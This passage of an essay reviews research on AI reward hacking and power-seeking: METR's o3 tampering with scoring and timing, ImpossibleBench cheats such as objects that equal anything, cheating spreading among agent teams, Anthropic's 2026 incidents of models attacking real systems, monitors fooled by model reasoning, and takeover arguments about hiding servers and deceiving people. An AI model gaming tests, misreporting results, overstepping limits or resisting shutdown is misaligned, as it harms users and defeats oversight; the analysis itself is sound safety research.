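METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a different kind of cheating from the boat's. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model a range of programming and AI research tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already worked out. It also disabled part of the timing, so its program seemed to take almost no time.

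o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general collection of software tasks and in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it cheated every time. METR thinks the rates may differ because the model could read the whole scoring program on the research tasks, which made loopholes easier to find. But those tasks may also have been harder.

The boat-racing agent had no concept of a race, but when METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On one research task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said that scientists needed the result for work with real consequences. METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived and that o3 may have recognized this. Still, METR knew of only one similar case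 among the people who had attempted its tasks, even though they had a financial incentive to score well.

This is strong evidence against the hope that understanding alone would end gaming. It doesn't rule out the other sceptical hope, that companies would fix the fault, and METR agreed that they had a commercial reason to try. But METR warned against the tempting fix of having a second model watch for cheating and penalizing whatever it catches, because this also rewards cheating that the second model can't detect. OpenAI had already found that such training sometimes produced cleverer cheats. METR preferred to repair the scoring program each time a cheat revealed a flaw in it.

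In the same year, Bondarenko and colleagues asked language models to beat a much stronger chess program. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often tampered with the game when they could not win by playing. Ordinary chat models generally did so only after a hint that normal play would fail. The experiment tested only one toy setting, so it can't show how models behave in ordinary work.

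Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to count cheating without judging each case. They altered the tests in standard programming tasks so that no correct program could pass. For example, a test might demand the answer 3 where the written specification implies 2. They told the models to follow the specification, report any faulty test and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had cheated.

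GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks taken from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those in a comparable set of short puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more on the software projects, as defenders would predict. But newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. Some of the methods were ingenious. For example, a model could leave the tests unchanged and return an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with.

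Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on the puzzles than on the software projects. On a version of the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. A similar change on the software projects lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 hand a faulty software task back to a person lowered it to 9%, though this option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost ended successful cheating but also made the models worse at honest work. Other AI models that looked for cheating caught 86% to 89% of it in the puzzles but only 42% to 65% in the software projects, which supports the prediction that cheating becomes harder to catch as the work becomes more complex.

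These rates apply when honest success is impossible, which is rare in ordinary work. They also don't show what causes the cheating, because GPT-5 differs from older models in much more than ability.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, came closer to isolating a cause. They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first further, mainly with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Their eight tests covered much more than code. In one, a customer service model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the test checked whether it left out the link more often with angry customers. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with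 a better one.

The further training increased gaming in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. Averaged across the pairs, the increase was 301% on the coding tests and 43% on the others. Much of the training used mathematics and code, so the models may have learned to cheat on those tasks and then done the same on others. Some of the increase reflects greater skill rather than a greater inclination to cheat, since the earlier models occasionally couldn't manage the task well enough to cheat at it. Giving a finished model more time to think raised gaming only slightly, and for every model it reduced gaming on at least one test. Training by reward therefore looks like a more important cause than intelligence. This gives sceptics little reassurance, because companies rely on such training for many of their recent gains.

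### Where rates have fallen

By late 2026 the leading companies' models were cheating much less on some tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a new benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Next were three other OpenAI models, then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Several other developers' models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of 10% or more. Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models on the market, so more capable models did not cheat more on this benchmark.

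Gray Swan says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. If the chances were independent, an agent with a 0.8% rate would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). At a 4.1% rate, the probability would be 98%.

Lower rates of gaming could mean that models have better aims, or that they have become better at recognizing tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the previous model, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%.

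The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint about what the testers wanted, much as the strict instructions did in *ImpossibleBench*. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the line, which might be a real improvement. Other runs were less encouraging. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of peralice's own benchmark, but it misreported the numbers its programs used, and its explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grading software of raising false alarms. It also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming test that nobody had designed as a trap.

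Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's risk report raises the same difficulty more generally. The risk report warns that models may recognize evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Cheating has declined on some tests, probably in part because of better training, but it is unknown how much of that decline would remain if a model thought nobody was checking. Sceptics were right that companies can reduce the kinds of cheating they measure, but METR's 2025 warning applies most to a model whose visible cheating has nearly stopped.

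### Cheating that passes between agents

All the rates so far describe models working alone. Companies increasingly run agents in teams that read and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied cheating in such teams through 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and instructions that forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test as faulty.

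Vaid varied what the agents could see before they submitted their work. Most of the experiments used a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| An empty record and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
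| A teammate's cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

One accepted cheat made most models cheat more often. The rate rose from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for another model in the same family as luna. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a teammate's successful cheat. Yet peralice found the same model cheating in about 30% of runs on a different benchmark. In an earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Rankings of models by honesty evidently depend heavily on the test.

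Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. They often gave it as their reason for copying, and there was also plenty of cheating when agents were told only how acceptance worked and had no cheat to copy. A sceptic could reply that such an agent is making a reasonable guess about what its employer really wants, as people do when a written rule conflicts with what their boss allows. But the instructions plainly forbade the cheat, and a third of agents copied one that a reviewer had rejected. Some of the copying may also have happened because a teammate's cheat showed agents the only kind of code that worked.

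Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that persistently cheated in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. In small teams, a second warning removed nearly all the cheating left after the first, if no agent had yet accepted the cheat.

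These results make low rates of cheating by single models less reassuring, since a company could test a model alone, find little cheating and then deploy it in teams. But the tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The habit also didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

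### From cheating to wider misconduct

In another of Vaid's experiments, cheating did carry over from one problem to the next. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. A fresh agent that received only the first agent's written notes cheated 39% of the time. This suggests that the effect was temporary and came from the conversation, not from a lasting change to the model.

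Betley and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects on a model. They trained language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of those answers said that AI should rule over humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same in both cases, so the models had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant would write it.

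In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied gaming a test because it is a milder fault than secretly sabotaging a user's program. They trained models on more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting the scoring rule on small, harmless tasks. The models went on to game new tasks, and one of them, GPT-4.1, also showed some unrelated misconduct, including giving users harmful advice and trying to avoid being shut down.

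Neither experiment shows that ordinary training turns models malicious. In both, researchers trained models to imitate a concentrated set of bad examples, whereas companies mix many kinds of training and remove cheats they notice. Only a minority of the answers were malicious, and most of those were statements rather than actions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call Taylor's tests "toyish and unrealistic", though they also cite research in which gameable rewards made models more likely to sabotage code and human oversight.

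These studies indicate that cheating could lead to worse conduct, depending on how developers train their models. Betley's classroom example suggests a remedy, since the same behaviour did much less damage when the training examples made it legitimate. This matters for the larger argument because a developer who accidentally rewards small cheats may also be teaching the model to behave worse in other ways.

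### The incidents of summer 2026

Defenders of the argument see the July attack on Hugging Face as the boat's small fault repeated on a larger scale, in systems with far more reach. Others see it as an ordinary security failure. The two views differ mainly on the remedy. Stronger security measures would be enough if the second view is right, but if the defenders are right, the agents would still pursue scores by forbidden means wherever those measures had a gap.

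Anthropic's incidents provide better evidence because the company published a detailed study of them. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the company to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. The company later found a fourth case. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

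At first Anthropic treated the incidents as a security problem. It called them closer to operational failures and told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, not as "evidence of misaligned goals". Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back, and that Amodei agreed it could have been handled better.

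In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that found two faults in the models themselves. They tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete their task. The researchers re-ran part of the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger clues that the target was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have inferred what its models believed from what they wrote.

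Some of the assessment's findings support the sceptics. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with one another or concealed what they had done, and some of them tried to stop. Anthropic also thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Additional alignment training may account for some of the improvement. Since the newer models always correctly said first that they were in a simulation, it is hard to know what they would do in reality.

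Some details are harder to reconcile with the sceptics' view. Pre-release testing had not revealed a fault this serious. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because it too accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real. Anthropic wrote that monitoring models and reducing reward hacking in training both become harder as models advance.

The security reading explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they kept attacking once they had good evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had already described milder forms of this fault, and access to the internet made it much more harmful. The incidents therefore support the defenders' claim that the same flaw does more damage when a system can do more. They don't show models seeking power for themselves.

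### Why the risk of catastrophe was still low

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made Anthropic less certain. The company's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low".

In October METR published an outside review of the reasoning behind that estimate, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that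 its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. Because METR depended on the company's own account, it could easily have missed something, but it had little reason to make the company's safeguards look worse than they were.

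Step 2 of the argument says that AI systems have done little harm so far because they are weak, not because engineers have corrected their behaviour. If METR's judgement is right, weakness does explain most of the absence of catastrophe. The falling rates of cheating show that engineers' corrections have helped too, but METR didn't think they were enough to rely on.

Limited capability also protects only temporarily, because it disappears as models improve, whereas better aims or stronger safeguards might keep working. Anthropic's case, too, begins with a claim about ability, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR's conclusion concerned the models of July 2026. Anthropic has since released stronger ones, and a judgement based on what models cannot do has to be made again for each.

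## Whether a capable system with a wrong goal would take power

A system with a wrong goal threatens everyone only if it would try to take power from people and could succeed. The agents that broke into real companies in the summer of 2026 were trying to complete tasks, and the published evidence doesn't show them gathering power for later use. The debate about whether a system would try to take power mostly concerns idealized agents that always choose the best means to their ends. Whether it could succeed is a more practical question, which depends on numbers, weapons and electricity.

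### Why different goals call for the same means

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), published on his own website, Omohundro argues that his chess-playing robot's harmless goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It could use more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

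In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would share some of the same means, and Bostrom discussed five: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people with all sorts of aims file tax returns, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

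A modest goal gives little protection. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check its count, because each check would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. This assumes that the agent can acquire the extra resources without giving up anything else it cares about.

Bostrom also described exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. And one that faces rivals of similar strength, or can't easily gather resources, may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort. His alarming conclusions mostly concern a superintelligence without serious rivals. If its goal were to calculate pi, such a machine might cooperate with people while that helped, then turn on them once it expected to calculate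 more digits without them.

Philosophers have since questioned individual items on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could rationally let people correct its goals, which would remove one motive for resisting them. The agent would still have the other motives for as long as it kept the goal.

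### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows what it values, so assume its values for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the agent needs to stay on to get its best outcome with probability 3/4. With 99 outcomes available by staying on, that probability would be 99%. The agent places no value on survival itself, but it usually needs to stay on because most of the outcomes it might want are available only that way.

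Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result of this kind. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a reward for each state, and actions that move the agent between states, sometimes with an element of chance. Their theorem takes any reward function and considers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, so it does not require random draws. In the example with four outcomes, an agent that values shutdown at 5 and the others at 3, 2 and 1 will choose shutdown. But those four numbers can go in 24 orders, and only six put the 5 on shutdown. In the other 18, again three-quarters, the agent will choose to stay on.

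In the paper, "most reward functions" means that for every reward function, at least as many shufflings favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Turner strengthened this result in a follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). It shows that at least three-quarters of the shufflings in the first paper's toy example favour avoiding shutdown, while the earlier proof guaranteed only half. The follow-up also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

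The papers define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each outcome's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the single shutdown outcome is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of the three outcomes available by staying on is worth 3/4. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power in this sense, even though it has not taken anything from anyone.

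The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent always takes the best action for its reward function and always knows which state it is in. The shutdown result also requires an agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose that staying on leads to a corridor and then to the three outcomes. A completely impatient agent would compare only the corridor with shutdown, so the probability that it prefers to stay on would fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

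Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks give an agent only a partial view of its situation. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to these cases, but they haven't proved it. They also conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Finally, they note that developers may be more likely to produce some shufflings than others, and critics of the theorem have concentrated on this caveat.

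### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad thinks the discussion runs together three claims of very different strength:

- **Usefulness:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

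An agent will not necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it, because agents care about more than one thing. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent that does pursue something useful will not necessarily go to catastrophic lengths to get it. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank to get rich, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity.

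To go that far, a misaligned system would need to make a particular kind of error, such as giving much too little weight to people's loss of control, or wanting something else so much that enough of it would outweigh that loss. Thorstad argues that evidence of ordinary misalignment, such as the watering agent with a bucket on its head, does not show that training will produce such errors. He then raises three objections to the theorem.

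His first objection is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which is different from wanting to disempower people. An agent that wants to save the whales can also do more if it stays on, and it might use its power entirely for good. This is correct, but an agent could disempower people without aiming to. If people kept trying to switch it off, the surest way to keep running might be to take away their ability to switch it off. The theorem does not compare this plan with hiding, persuading people or complying, so it does not establish which would be best for the agent.

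In another objection, developers replace the single shutdown outcome with nine harmless ones in an imaginary place called Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep in nine different ways and can never leave. Nine of the 12 outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the same counting argument implies that three-quarters of agents would go there voluntarily. If that were true, developers could make their systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine outcomes are much the same and value them alike, but in that case the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

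Dreamland shows that the 3/4 depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes, so it can't be read as a forecast. Dreamland is a weaker objection to the underlying idea, which doesn't need counting. An agent whose goal concerns the outside world, such as building a bridge, has a reason to avoid shutdown and all nine versions of Dreamland, because the bridge goes unbuilt in all of these cases. Developers do train agents for such goals, since that is what customers pay for. The argument then depends on which goals training produces and how strongly the agent holds them, and the theorem doesn't model training.

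Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values may produce a set that the agent could not easily have had. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but his upbringing made that swap very unlikely. If he could also blackmail or murder her, far more of the shufflings would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

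This is a sound objection to treating all shufflings as equally likely. But the comparison with a decently raised person assumes that training works about as well as a good upbringing, which is the point in dispute. Claude Mythos 5 evidently understood more than it acted on when it kept attacking despite signs that its target was real. But recklessness in a security exercise is very different from trying to take over the world, so the incident doesn't establish that a system with a wrong goal would pursue it catastrophically.

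Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a related difficulty with an earlier step in the argument, the claim that power promotes many goals. This claim needs an account of what promoting a goal means. Sharadin considers one account based on probability and another based on fit, and concludes that neither supports the dangerous version of that claim.

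### What an agent with unknown goals would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what rationality alone would lead an agent with randomly selected desires to do. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or give it more options later.

The bias towards preserving desires supports Bostrom, but the biases together don't give an agent reason to seize power, since an attempt to overthrow humanity would leave a great deal to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. When commenters on a draft asked which bias would outweigh the others in a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had no idea. He challenged anyone who objected to his way of assigning random desires to propose a better one.

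Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers both Gallow and Thorstad with a qualified defence of the thesis. He considers an agent that maximizes the expected value of its goals. Nobody knows what those goals are, so he treats every outcome as equally likely to be the agent's favourite, but he assumes that the agent cares about something. He describes each position the agent could be in by the set of gambles it could choose from there. If one position offers every gamble that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that survives can still do nothing. If the first position expands the agent's choices in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly prefer it and will accept some loss or risk to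 get there.

Real choices are seldom so clear-cut. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two kinds of influence. A veto lets it rule out any one outcome, after which the other three are equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
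| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agents want different kinds of power, so nobody can predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

His exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any agent of this kind, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. He concludes that most such agents would be tempted by it if they had a good chance of getting it, unless they could already expect something very desirable or pursuing it had serious drawbacks. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many competing powers where none can hope to dominate.

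Suppose near-absolute power is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0, and let c be the value it expects if it leaves people in charge. The agent gains by trying to take power when its chance of success is greater than c. If it expects 0.9 under human control, it should try only if its chance is above 90%, but if it expects 0.01, a 2% chance is enough. An aversion to seizing power that lowers the value of any attempt by k would raise the threshold to c + k. Developers could therefore try to make success less likely, make cooperation more rewarding, or instill the aversion. Tarsney allows for such an aversion but notes that if we know nothing about an agent's values, it is just as likely to be attracted to power.

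An agent can gain power without taking it from someone else. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that aligning them will be hard. But he thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

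### Whether language models are agents of this kind

Turner's theorem and Tarsney's proofs both apply to an agent with a single, stable ranking of outcomes. Present language models don't behave much like such an agent. In the cheating tests, for example, small changes in wording sometimes changed their behaviour a lot. A system with a fixed goal wouldn't usually vary so much with the wording of a request, but it might if the wording affected whether it expected to be caught. Present tests can't reliably distinguish a system doing this from one without a fixed goal.

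Tarsney notes that a language model isn't especially agent-like on its own, but becomes more so when developers build it into a language agent that plans and acts. He expects people to build increasingly agent-like systems because they can replace human labour. How closely future systems resemble the agents in the theorems will depend partly on commercial choices, which favour systems that persist through long tasks.

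Some instrumental behaviour comes with any long task. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, compares an AI system to a bed, whose purpose comes from the people who make and use it, not from the wood. But once people give a system a goal that takes a long time to achieve, it needs certain conditions to achieve it. An agent managing a company's accounts for a month, for example, needs electricity, access and permission for the whole month. Fourie thinks people should manage such tendencies as features of the systems rather than try to eliminate them as faults, but acknowledges that empirical evidence about them is limited.

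The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence, because the break-ins were a means to a testing goal, like the crimes of Omohundro's chess robot. The note asking one agent to accept its own deletion fits Bostrom's account, though not the popular image of a machine desperate to survive. Bostrom wrote that software agents, which can easily copy themselves exactly, need not care much about any particular copy and would have more reason to preserve their goals.

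Current models therefore show the means-end reasoning that the theory requires, but published evidence does not show that they have a lasting goal that would make near-absolute power worth having. A model might acquire such a goal through training on longer projects, or might already have one and conceal it. The theorems and incidents do not establish how likely either possibility is.

### Whether an attempt could succeed

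Even Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, admitted that it was very difficult to convey specific scenarios for how a catastrophe would happen, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi".

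In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI of roughly human ability would be enough to defeat humanity because there could be so many copies of it, whereas many accounts rely on a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody else can understand. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates of how much each takes, he calculates that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computers that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, or 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

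When Karnofsky says AI systems could defeat humanity, he means they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they would want to and assumes that they would coordinate. They would not need bodies, since they could pay, deceive or threaten people into helping them, and they could operate robots remotely. The obvious countermeasure is to switch off the servers. He suggests that the systems would behave well until they had servers that were safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent these servers, or the systems might hide them inside a company by convincingly appearing to do ordinary work.

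The number of copies is uncertain because it depends on the cost of running a model that doesn't exist yet. Models that reason at length are expensive to run, so there might be far fewer copies than Karnofsky estimates. But even a hundredth of his figure would be several million skilled workers working around the clock, and his argument requires only that there be too many for people to control.

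The argument is weaker on whether AI systems would coordinate. Karnofsky rejects the idea that rival companies' systems would keep one another in check, because he thinks the outcome depends on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of people. This assumes that the systems would side with one another. Copies of one model would probably share whatever goal its training produced, and the agents in July did communicate secretly. But models from different developers would presumably have different faults, and a system whose goal conflicts with another's may do better by helping people stop the other system. The danger is therefore greatest if one developer is far ahead or if most of the world relies on copies of the same model.

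### What it would take to kill everyone

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer's article in Scientific American, describes his study at RAND with two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction, since survivors might rebuild.

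They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all the world's 12,000 or more warheads, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Gulf News reports that they also judged AI currently unable to cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions.

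Disease is a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The RAND team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but an AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. In the study's scenario, people still plan and carry out the attack.

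Vermeer's team also thought an AI could make the planet uninhabitable with greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes would be enough, which is less than the weight of the plastic people produce each year. But it would be hard for the AI to make that much without anyone noticing and stopping it.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

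1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running once there were no people to maintain it.

He thinks developers might create a system with all four, possibly without meaning to. He favours investing in AI safety but not halting development, because people also care about the benefits.

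In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more worried about disease. They argue that safety assessments may give false reassurance by assuming that making a weapon requires practical know-how that nobody can learn from text. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. Their case concerns people misusing AI, so it shows that a weapon may be easier to obtain, not that an AI system would choose to use it.

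### Losing control without dying out

Vermeer's requirements apply to an AI that attacks while people can still resist. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that a system could take control first and would then have no need to hurry. It could, for example, order some people to make weapons under a false pretext, or set one part of the population against another. Past genocides show that rulers do not need advanced technology to kill a population under their control.

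This makes RAND's results less reassuring. The study shows that killing everyone in a single campaign would be extremely hard, but it does not examine how hard it would be to take power, which involves different obstacles. A system that still depended on people to run power stations and make chips would have a strong reason to keep them alive but no reason to leave them in charge.

Permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives, so the larger argument requires permanence but not extinction. Human dictators die, and they need officials and soldiers who may desert them. An AI that could copy itself and operate its own factories would have neither weakness, but its copies might come to disagree, and a rival system might overthrow it. Thorstad also cites work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who separates several meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many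 of them could fall well short of catastrophe. People who lost some influence to machines but could still reverse the arrangement would not have lost control permanently.

Extinction could also happen without any machine trying to take power. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intended it. They illustrate each category with a story.

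| Who intends to kill | Story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy. Farmland gives way to solar panels, and people starve. |
| A state | Countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically, and small border violations escalate into a world war. |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its staff. |
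| A few individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack with AI in a simulated world until they have removed every flaw. |
| An AI system | A social media AI gets a company employee to steal a general AI, and the two take over. Once they no longer need people, they use them as raw material. |

The categories cover every case because they include every possible answer to the question about intent. For the same reason, they can't be used to tell how likely each case is. They also leave out futures in which people survive but are not in control, and extinction through falling birth rates.

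Only the last story resembles the argument that Omohundro and Bostrom began. In the story where nobody intends to kill, people lose control long before they starve, mostly through their own decisions. They elect machines that govern well and buy from machines that work cheaply, until they have too few votes and too little money to protect their food supply. Critch and Tsimerman also cite research by Kulveit and colleagues on this kind of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over politics, the economy and culture. Training systems not to seize power would not prevent this loss, because people would be giving power away.

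## How much time there would be to correct course

Whether machines seize power or people hand it over gradually, people can reverse the process only up to some point. Step 5 of the argument is that they may have little time before they reach it. That claim combines three questions that people often treat as one: when general AI will arrive, how fast its ability will grow afterwards, and whether anyone would recognise the point while they could still act.

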